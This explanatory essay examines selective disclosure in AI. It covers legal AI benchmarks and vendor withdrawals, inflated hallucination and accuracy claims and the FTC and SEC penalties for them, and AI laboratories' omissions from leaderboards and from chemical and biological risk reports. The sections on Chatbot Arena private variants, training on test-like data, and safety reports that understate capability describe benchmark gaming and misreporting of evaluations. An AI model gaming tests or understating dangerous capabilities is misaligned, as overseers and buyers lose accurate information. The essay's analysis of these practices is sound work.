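Most AI products have no equivalent of the public tournaments that AI forecasting companies can enter, so buyers depend on occasional independent tests. In those tests, several legal AI tools have beaten human lawyers, while other products have fallen far short of their advertising. Vendors can often stay out of a test or choose which results to release. US regulators act against false claims, but the penalties in recent cases look too small to deter many vendors.

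### A legal AI test that vendors could leave

In February 2025, the testing company Vals AI published the first *Vals Legal AI Report*, which compared AI tools with human lawyers on seven tasks. Law firms supplied questions from their own work, along with criteria for a correct answer. Outside lawyers answered the same questions without knowing they were part of a study. A language model marked all the answers against the firms' criteria.

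Vendors took part voluntarily and chose which tasks to enter. They could also withdraw from any task before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* (2025) reports that they could do so after seeing their results, but that the withdrawal would be public.

LexisNexis, one of the largest legal information companies, withdrew its Lexis+ AI from three tasks after Vals had written the report. The four remaining products were Harvey Assistant, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver. Harvey and vLex each withdrew from one task. The table shows the percentage scores. Redlining means marking up changes to a contract, and EDGAR is the US database of company filings.

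| Task | Lawyers | Harvey | CoCounsel | Vincent AI | Oliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 71.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 64.0 |
| Questions about a document | 70.1 | 94.8 | 89.6 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarising | 50.3 | 72.1 | 77.2 | 58.9 | 62.4 |
| Redlining | 79.7 | 59.4 | not entered | 53.6 | not entered |
| Transcript analysis | 53.7 | 77.8 | not entered | 64.8 | not entered |
| Chronologies | 80.2 | 80.2 | 78.0 | withdrew | 66.9 |
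| EDGAR research | 70.1 | withdrew | not entered | not entered | 55.2 |

The report gives Harvey's redlining score as 65.0% in a table but 59.4% in the text. The lower figure is probably right. The task had 69 pass-or-fail checks, and 41 passes would give 59.4%, but no whole number of passes would give 65.0%.

At least one AI tool beat the lawyers on four tasks, and Harvey tied them on a fifth. Some of the lawyers' low scores came from short answers that left out details the criteria required. Asked whether a party could end a contract for breach, for example, the lawyers correctly said yes but did not mention the period allowed for fixing the breach.

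A vendor can look better by choosing which tasks to enter, even if it never withdraws from any. On the four tasks that both Harvey and CoCounsel entered, Harvey averaged just over 80% and CoCounsel averaged 79.5%. CoCounsel entered no other tasks, but Harvey entered two more, and its overall average fell to 76.6% because one of them was redlining, where both of the AI tools that took part did badly.

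### The market leaders stay away

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) tested legal research separately. Three specialist products and ChatGPT answered 200 questions about US law, and lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the human lawyers scored 69%.

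LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports accuracy scores of 81% for Counsel Stack, 80% for Alexi, 80% for ChatGPT, 79% for Midpage and 71% for the lawyers. With 200 questions, chance could move a score near 80% by about 5 points in either direction, so the order of the four products means little. But ChatGPT scored lower on sources, at 70% compared with an average of 76% for the specialist products.

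The three largest legal research companies were missing from the published benchmark results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis told LawNext they had not opted in, but did not say why. vLex had agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. Its spokesperson said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools.

The withdrawal was less public this time. Vals' report mentions vendors that had earlier opted into legal research and then "chose not to be included", but does not name them. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says at least one big vendor took part and then did not want its results shown. That vendor was probably vLex.

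### How much each absence reveals

LexisNexis's withdrawal in February is the most suspicious, because the company could see its results before withdrawing. In a statement quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, it said that a major upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate". The upgrade was real, and the old version's score may well have understated the new version's quality. But a vendor whose old version had scored excellently could have published the score and added that the new version was better.

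LexisNexis's score was therefore probably unflattering, though it may not have been terrible. A score of 80% for answering questions about a document would have beaten the lawyers by ten points but still looked poor beside Harvey's 94.8%. If one vendor in four would withdraw for reasons unrelated to its score, then by the earlier calculation for silent sellers, two thirds of the vendors that withdraw scored in the bottom third. The upgrade explanation also became less convincing in October, when LexisNexis could have entered the new version but did not.

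Harvey withdrew from the EDGAR task, where the one remaining AI product scored 15 points below the lawyers. Harvey probably did badly too, but buyers lost little information because its other six scores were public. vLex's withdrawal from the chronology task is harder to explain. vLex let Vals publish a redlining score 26 points below the lawyers', so it was evidently willing to show some bad results.

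In October, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis stayed out of the testing before they could see any results. They may still have had a good idea of how their products would do. *From Testcase to Trust* (Alexander and Nodler, 2025), published three weeks before the report, describes Thomson Reuters' extensive internal testing of CoCounsel.

Market leaders also have a reason to stay out of comparisons even when their products are good. Artificial Lawyer points out that a big brand has more to lose, even if it falls short by only 1%. If five products were equally good, the best-known one would miss first place four times out of five by chance. Customers who had assumed it was the best would then see it ranked, say, third.

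These products' absence is therefore weak evidence that they were bad. It is somewhat better evidence that the companies did not expect to win clearly, since a vendor confident of a ten-point lead would have had little reason to fear bad luck. This matters to a law firm that pays extra for a famous product, especially since ChatGPT matched the specialist products on accuracy.

vLex's withdrawal in October tells buyers more than the other two absences, because vLex had already agreed to take part. Its objection has some merit. The test sent each product single questions with no follow-up, and did not use the products' specialised workflows. But vLex could have raised this before it joined. There may be another explanation, since the software company Clio had bought vLex in June and a new owner may have had different priorities.

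Competitors can make a vendor's absence from a test more damaging by pointing it out. In its announcement of the October results, Alexi (2025) noted that many well-known legal technology companies had chosen not to participate. This helps buyers who would otherwise not notice that anyone was missing, like the filmgoers who did not realise that a film had no reviews.

### Thomson Reuters' own tests

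Thomson Reuters now publishes results from CoCoBench, a benchmark that it built itself and describes as hundreds of legal tasks written by attorneys (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Tyler Alexander's *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (August 2026) reports how the company's CoCounsel Legal did on 50 of them. Each task would take a lawyer about six hours, and CoCounsel finished each one in under eight minutes. Experienced attorneys preferred CoCounsel's answer to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

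This is an impressive result. A product exactly as good as the experts would win 50% of the time if the attorneys never called a tie. With only 50 tasks, a result of 40% is compatible with the product being that good. But the announcement gives no score for any rival, so it does not help a law firm choose between vendors. A buyer would also want to know how the company picked these 50 tasks.

Two weeks earlier, Thomson Reuters had compared its new language model, Thomson, with rivals. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) examines the claim that Thomson "matches the best" and "beats the rest". Thomson came first in three of seven categories and last in coding. It had extra computing time for some tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning mode switched off. Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, Joel Hron, said the extra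 time had raised Thomson's average only from 0.787 to 0.789, and that GPT-5.5's reasoning results had not been ready in time.

A second test used 53 legal research questions. Thomson could search the company's legal databases, while its rivals had to search the open web. Thomson won, as almost any good model would have with that advantage. When LawNext asked how the models would compare if they all had the same databases, Hron said the company had tested this too. Four models scored between 0.81 and 0.91, and Thomson scored 0.89.

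So at least one rival beat Thomson when both had the same sources. Thomson Reuters had this result but announced a less equal comparison, and disclosed the fairer one only because a journalist asked. A score of 0.89 is still good, and Hron did answer the question. The case shows why a buyer should ask a vendor which other comparisons it has run.

Other vendors also win their own tests. GC AI's *In-House Legal Bench* reports that GC AI beat ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in every category of legal task. The result may be accurate, but a company that builds a benchmark around the work its product does has a good chance of coming first. Vals discloses that at least one vendor in each report was also its customer, which is a milder conflict of interest.

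### Advertised claims and independent results

Some independent researchers have tested products without giving vendors the chance to withdraw. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. For example, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

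In an older case, Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, offered software that warned hospitals which patients might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the software on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The main measure was the chance that it would give a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

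| Product | Vendor's claim | Independent result |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" | Hallucinations in 17% of answers |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Avoids hallucinations by relying on trusted content | Hallucinations in 33% of answers |
| Epic sepsis model | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |

The LexisNexis comparison is less straightforward than it looks because the company's claim, quoted in the preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), covers only linked citations. A link can lead to a real case that does not support the answer, and LexisNexis could say it had promised only the link. But many lawyers would take "hallucination-free" to mean they could rely on the answer. Magesh and colleagues point out that marketing materials often do not define the term.

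Some critics also considered the questions contrived, according to Legal IT Insider, so error rates in ordinary work may have been lower. The tools have improved a great deal since 2024, so these figures should not be used to judge products on sale in 2026. But the results show that the vendors' claims were too strong at the time. The tools still hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal database, which did so in 43% of its answers.

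Much of the gap between Epic's claim and the test result may come from which scores were counted. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis began, because a later warning is of little use. When they included scores from up to three hours after it began, the result rose from 0.63 to 0.80, which is within the range Epic had claimed. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Epic disputed the study's approach and later overhauled the model.

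Many medical AI products have no published tests. Antonissen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 products with European certification. In 2023, 66% of the products had at least one paper, compared with 36% of 100 products in 2020. Most papers measured only technical performance or diagnostic accuracy. Only 31% of the products had evidence about effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs, and fewer than half of the papers were independent of the vendor.

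In 2020, most radiology AI products had nothing published about them, so a missing paper meant little. By 2023 most had at least one paper, which makes a missing one a worse sign. A published paper still doesn't show that a product works well, because vendors help produce many of the papers and may be slower to publish disappointing results.

### Contracts that forbid buyers to publish tests

Some software licences forbid buyers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's permission. Programmers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 1983 he and two colleagues published tests of several databases, in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle then added the ban to its licence, and other database companies adopted similar terms.

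These bans make testing more expensive for buyers as a group. Suppose 50 law firms are considering the same tool, and a proper trial costs $40,000. If the first firm could publish its results, each of the others could save most of that money. Under a ban, either all 50 run a trial, for a total of $2 million, or some buy without one. Vals says only the largest law firms can generally afford to test several products side by side.

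A vendor that can waive its ban on publishing test results can allow good results and block bad ones, so the published results will be too flattering. Buyers therefore can't infer much from a lack of complaints from other customers.

Vendors have a legitimate worry about unfair tests, because a customer may set up the software badly and a competitor may do so on purpose. Requiring testers to publish their methods would deal with most of these problems without a ban. In 2021 the data company Databricks dropped its own ban, on condition that competitors who tested its products let it test theirs.

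The law gives buyers limited help when vendors restrict published reviews. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, a maker of antivirus software, from telling customers they could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop individuals from reviewing what they buy, but it probably does little for a hospital or law firm that has negotiated its own contract. Such a buyer can ask the vendor to remove any ban on publishing reviews before signing, and the vendor's answer may be informative.

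Outside researchers face a similar problem. Legal IT Insider says the Stanford University team behind the hallucination study tested products without the vendors' consent or an official licence. Vals asked for consent and got full access and technical help, but this also let vendors decline to take part.

### Evidence before advertising

US law requires vendors to have evidence before they advertise a factual claim, though it doesn't generally make them publish their tests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, set out this rule in a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, an article on the case, a claim without a "reasonable basis" breaks the law even if it is true. A later FTC policy statement confirms that advertisers need this basis before they publish the claim.

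Requiring vendors to have evidence for a claim when they advertise it makes enforcement easier. The FTC would need a good test of the product to prove that a claim of 98% accuracy is false, but it can ask what evidence the vendor had when the advertisement appeared to prove that the claim is unsubstantiated. A vendor that never tested its product therefore can't defend itself by saying it didn't know whether the claim was true.

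Workado advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, about as good as a coin toss. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the detector's model was trained to classify only academic writing, while customers used it mostly for marketing text. Workado may therefore have advertised a detector that worked only on academic writing as one that worked on any text.

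The FTC gave the order final approval in August 2025. It requires Workado to keep its evidence and to post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. This goes further than the general rule, which lets a vendor withhold its evidence until the FTC asks for it. If every AI vendor had to do the same, buyers could read a description of the evidence for each claim.

An FTC list of AI cases includes IntelliVision, which had said its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias, and Evolv, which sold AI security screening. In March 2024, the SEC (2024) charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with telling clients they used AI in ways they did not. It is even harder for a client to check whether an adviser uses AI at all than to check a claim of accuracy, because the client sees only the advice.

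### Are the penalties large enough?

A penalty deters a false claim only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is larger than the gain from the claim. If a false claim brings in $1 million of extra profit and the chance of punishment is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $20 million, and actual payments have been far smaller.

| Company | Allegation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | Claimed to use AI in ways that it did not | $225,000 |
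| Global Predictions (2024) | Claimed to use AI in ways that it did not | $175,000 |
| Workado (2025) | Advertised 98% accuracy without good evidence | None in the order |
| Air AI (2026) | Promised high earnings and refunds | $50,000 |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms (2026) | Made false claims about an "Active Listening" AI marketing service | $930,000 in total |

The two SEC penalties come from WilmerHale's *SEC Brings Two More “AI Washing” Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers* (2024), and the Cox Media Group figure comes from the FTC (2026). If Delphia had faced a 10% chance of punishment, its penalty would have been enough to deter only false claims worth less than $22,500. The real chance is unknown but probably low, because regulators bring only a handful of these cases a year, and there were already more than 80 AI assistants for lawyers alone in early 2025.

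A larger fine does not always deter false claims, as the Air AI case shows. The company sold AI software and business coaching to small businesses, and the FTC (2025) alleged that some customers lost as much as $250,000. The National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026) dates the settlement to 24 March 2026. The FTC obtained an $18 million judgment but suspended most of it because Air AI and its owners could not pay. They have to pay $50,000, a fifth of the largest loss alleged. A bigger fine would not deter a company that has no money left, so the ban on selling business opportunities may matter more.

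A false claim costs a company more than what it pays regulators. The company also has to pay lawyers, and it may lose customers or face private lawsuits. Workado had to email its customers about the settlement and has to file compliance reports. Once the FTC has issued a final order, each violation of it can cost up to $53,088. Workado now has much more reason to be honest than a vendor that no regulator has noticed.

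If penalties were ruinous, careful vendors would stop publishing numbers, because even a carefully tested claim about a good product can turn out to be wrong. The reasonable-basis rule reduces this danger because liability depends on the evidence the vendor had at the time. Enforcement may also be moving towards other questions. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes a proposal about developers that alter their models' outputs to satisfy state laws, which has little to do with exaggerated advertising.

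Bad publicity may have done more than fines to change legal AI marketing. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) compares old and new versions of vendors' websites. LexisNexis replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of its 2024 post "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". vLex changed "safeguarding against hallucination" to "trust but verify". These changes came after the Stanford study was first released, but court cases about invented citations probably contributed too.

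Not every vendor exaggerated. LLRX found little evidence that Harvey ever promised to eliminate hallucinations, and in October 2024 Harvey published a benchmark of its own hallucination rate. When vendors did exaggerate, customers bore some of the cost. A court imposed a $3,500 fine on one lawyer who had relied on LexisNexis's assurance about citations.

The new wording is legally safer for the vendor but harder to test. Researchers can count hallucinations, but they can't measure whether a citation is "trustworthy" until the vendor defines the word. Thomson Reuters similarly promotes "Fiduciary-Grade AI". The reasonable-basis rule covers factual claims, so a vendor that fears punishment can switch to a phrase that asserts no particular fact. Any competitor can use the same phrase, so it isn't evidence of a better product. Buyers can ask for a figure that supports the phrase and write it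 into the contract.

### When a guarantee separates good sellers from bad

A vendor can also make its claim believable by promising to pay when the product fails. If a vendor refunds $100 for every error, a system that is wrong 5% of the time will cost it an average of $5 per use, while one that is wrong 30% of the time will cost it $30.

If buyers will pay 15 more per use for a system with the guarantee, the better seller gains 10 by offering it, and the worse seller would lose 15. Only the better seller offers it, so buyers can tell the two apart without testing them. Any premium between 5 and 30 has this effect. If each error costs buyers 100, they gain too, because they pay an extra 15 and avoid the average loss of 30 from using the worse system.

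This works only if buyers get refunds. Many will not notice an error, will be unable to prove it, or will decide that claiming a refund isn't worth the trouble. The table shows what happens at a premium of 15 when vendors pay refunds for only some errors.

| Share of errors refunded | Better seller's cost per use | Worse seller's cost per use | Who gains by offering the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
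| 100% | 5 | 30 | Only the better seller |
| 60% | 3 | 18 | Only the better seller |
| 50% | 2.5 | 15 | The better seller; the worse one breaks even |
| 20% | 1 | 6 | Both |

Once the share of errors refunded falls below half, both sellers offer the guarantee, so buyers can no longer use it to tell them apart. A lower premium would still separate them. If sellers refund 20% of errors, for example, the premium has to be between 1 and 6.

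Guarantees therefore suit products whose errors are easy to recognise. A lawyer can look up a citation and show that the case does not exist. A hospital would have a harder time proving that a sepsis alert was wrong, because staff treat the patient once the alert sounds. For products like sepsis alerts, a guarantee might work better if an outside expert checked a random sample of cases and the vendor paid according to the error rate.

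The wording of a guarantee can also reduce refunds. A vendor may define an error so narrowly that few failures count, or cap the refund at the price of the service. If the price is 2 per use, a capped refund costs the better seller 0.1 per use and the worse seller 0.6. A promise to "deliver excellent results" costs neither seller anything, because no customer can prove that the seller broke it.

Even a large, specific guarantee is worthless if the seller won't honour it. ConsumerAffairs reports that Air AI promised to repay customers two to three times their investment if they didn't make a profit, but rarely did so, according to the FTC. A company that honoured a guarantee of two and a half times the price would lose money if more than 40% of its customers failed to profit, even before other costs. If it paid only one valid claim in 50, it would spend at most 5% of its revenue on refunds.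 An extravagant guarantee from an unknown company may therefore be a warning sign. It is more credible if the company has insured the promise or placed the money to cover it with a third party.

Good vendors may have legitimate reasons to avoid guarantees. A faulty update could cause errors for every customer on the same day, and the resulting claims could bankrupt a small company. Guarantees also attract customers with unusually hard cases and give them less reason to check the output. If harder cases raised the better system's error rate from 5% to 20%, its seller would lose money at a premium of 15. A vendor can limit this risk by guaranteeing only a defined type of work, such as checking citations to US federal cases.

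## What do AI laboratories leave out of their published results, and why?

Most sellers of legal AI want to look as capable as possible. An AI laboratory, meaning a company that builds its own leading models, also wants customers and investors to see a strong model, but publishing a very strong result may attract regulation or help a rival. A laboratory may therefore leave out a result because it is very strong or because it is weak.

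### What a model release contains

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores and a system card (also called a model card or model report) that describes its safety tests. It rarely lists the tests it ran but left out, or the scores of earlier versions. Readers often can't tell how many attempts a score required, how much work went into the prompts, or whether the model saw the test questions in training.

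Details such as the number of attempts a model gets can change its score a lot. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a laboratory could truthfully report either figure.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. The records for 96.5% of these results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The developers' records included none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' included 17% on average. Some of this gap may come from the collection method, which relied heavily on leaderboards and databases and could have missed settings that developers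 published elsewhere.

In the study, 98% of the model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, but readers can't check this without knowing the settings.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, faced a similar puzzle when two reports gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same programming test. An afternoon of reading did not fully explain the gap. They then audited the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks evaluate agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The table shows average disclosure scores, where 1 is full disclosure.

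| What the paper should disclose | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Version, questions used and marking method | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Software and tools around the model | 0.44 | – |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models. Without that figure, a reader may not know whether a score came from one attempt per task or the best of a thousand. The row that applies only to agents does not explain the overall difference, because the agent papers average 0.36 when that row is excluded.

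One person scored this small audit, which covered benchmark designers' papers rather than laboratories' product announcements. Still, it suggests that innocent omission is common. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements, and many benchmark designers are academics with no model to sell. A missing setting in a laboratory's report is therefore weak evidence of concealment.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

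Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

Chatbot Arena published scores only for publicly available models, so a developer could test many variants privately, release the one that scored highest and leave the other scores unpublished. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used about 5,800 of the site's contests, collected between January and March 2025, to identify which developers had supplied the anonymous models. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main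 leaderboard.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies. They used Cohere's models to measure how much a developer gains by submitting more than one variant. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

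LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the difference between the identical copies' scores to ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from noise. With margins of about 20 points either way, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average. The best of 27 would score about 21 points too high, by the best-of-*N* formula used earlier for investment funds.

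The two sides also disagree about the total gain from private testing. The paper's summary reports that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, while its main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena objects that these figures depend on the researchers' arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

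LMArena is probably right that new votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but the part that comes from voters actually liking one variant more remains. LMArena sees this as a benefit because the site helps developers find their best model. But the variant that voters prefer may not be the best at other work.

Training on questions similar to those in a test can greatly improve a model's score without a comparable improvement elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar requests. When the share of Arena data in training rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the result doesn't show how much a developer would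 gain on the live site.

LMArena also says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the new model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived. The fresh votes should remove most of the luck from the score, but buyers still won't see how the losing variants scored.

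### Three reports on chemical and biological risk

Safety reports have gaps too. STREAM is a checklist of what a developer should disclose when it tests whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025. The number of criteria varies because some did not apply to every test.

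| Developer and model | Criteria at least partly met | A detail that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | How an easier version of a virology test affected the result |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | A sample question from a private test of bioweapons knowledge |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Human experts' scores |

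Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress, but on a harder version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

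Both omissions made a model look less capable than it was, in an area where a high score is bad news. The companies may not have intended this. The test's designers published their recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out. Google DeepMind's report included margins of error for a version of the same test, while the other two left them out.

All three reports failed to meet the same seven of the 23 criteria. For example, none fully described how the developer had prompted the model, or said what results would have changed its conclusion about risk. A laboratory could therefore work hard to get the best score on a programming test, make little effort on a weapons test, and publish two accurate scores that are not comparable. The study does not show that any laboratory did this.

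These three reports were among the most detailed available. Reed and colleagues left out other companies partly because some had published no report for their main model, or too little to compare. They judged the three reports against a standard that did not exist when the companies wrote them. They also had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### How two audiences break the unraveling argument

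Unraveling depends on every seller wanting to look better. Suppose equal numbers of laboratories have models of each grade from 1 to 5, and each laboratory can prove its model's grade or stay silent. Customers pay a price equal to the grade they expect, as in the earlier example. But regulators block the sale of any model they know to be a 5, so a laboratory that proves its model is a 5 earns nothing.

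The 5s therefore stay silent. If only the 1s joined them, customers would pay a silent laboratory 3, the average of 1 and 5. The 2s would then gain by staying silent too, which would lower the average to 2.67. The 3s and 4s would still earn more by publishing, so they publish.

The silent laboratories now include those with the two worst grades and those with the best. A customer who assumes that a silent laboratory has a 1 will be wrong two times out of three, as will a regulator who assumes it has a 5.

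Regulators could fix this by blocking silent laboratories too. Every laboratory with a grade below 5 would then publish, and regulators could infer that a silent one had a 5. But this would also punish laboratories that have no evidence to publish, and regulators may lack the power to do it.

Silence is also hard to interpret when outsiders don't know which audience a laboratory cares about more. Suppose half of the laboratories mainly want to impress customers and hide grades 1 and 2, while the other half mainly want to reassure regulators and hide grades 4 and 5. The average grade of the silent laboratories is 3, the same as for all laboratories, so outsiders learn nothing about average quality from silence.

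Competition and security concerns can also make a laboratory prefer to look weaker than it is. Rivals can learn from a high score what is possible and how far behind they are, and evidence that a model is good at hacking may attract people who want to steal it. A laboratory can avoid some of these problems by showing its results to regulators privately. Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share test details with national AI safety institutes. Regulators may therefore know about unpublished results that customers can't see.

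### Stock offerings and unreleased models

A company that plans to sell shares to the public has to convince investors that it will grow while assuring governments that its models are safe. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes both companies trying to do this. OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic said that its updated models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often.

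The other audience could interpret either announcement differently. Investors may take "critical" as a sign that OpenAI is ahead of its rivals, while regulators may worry that Anthropic has weakened its safeguards. A share prospectus makes it harder to tell the two audiences different things, because both can read it and investors can sue over important omissions. But a company may not have to include a poor score on one benchmark. US rules also limit promotional statements around a share offering, so even a company with excellent results may say little for a while.

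Outsiders know even less about models that a laboratory has not released. Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on charts that the company published in December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

A laboratory might say nothing about an internal model because the model is unfinished, disappointing or dangerous, or because the laboratory wants to surprise competitors. Its silence is therefore very weak evidence about how good the model is.

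机器之心 also reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. That number is the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. His statement could please investors, because it suggests the company is efficient, and regulators, who may have feared larger models.

### Why did Anthropic publish its perplexity figures?

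Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions of the next word fragment are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Laboratories usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower value of either means better predictions.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that they could inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. This is a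 fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree not to cross a limit on loss until they could monitor their models well enough.

This put pressure on Anthropic. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) called on Anthropic and other laboratories to publish their figures too. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that laboratories rarely share such data.

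This resembles unraveling, but OpenAI's proposal had also changed the incentives. Under a limit on loss, the laboratory with the best pretraining would have to stop first, so a very low loss was no longer purely an advantage.

Anthropic may have published because silence could have led customers to think it was behind, and regulators to suspect it was far ahead or unwilling to cooperate. Kaplan's simpler explanation is that he wants to work with other laboratories on shared measures. The publication is consistent with either explanation.

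Anthropic's disclosed figures don't show whether it is ahead of OpenAI, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Outsiders can't check the figures either. If a limit came into force, a laboratory could make its loss look higher by choosing code that is harder to predict.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures show that GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss near 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress perplexity doesn't capture. At a fixed perplexity, these models improved 52% as fast as the best of them did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading laboratories, a laboratory that published only its loss would leave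 out about half of its progress.

Kaplan has a good argument that a limit on loss alone would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains models by rewarding successful outputs. He warns that this may be more dangerous. Anthropic has an interest in which measure regulators choose, but the comparison of GPT-4o and o1 supports him.

### Innocent reasons and how to check them

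Laboratories sometimes stop reporting a test because it no longer distinguishes between models. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU, presumably for this reason. This is believable because many companies stopped when scores were already near the maximum. It would be much less believable if one company stopped reporting a test on which its rivals were still improving.

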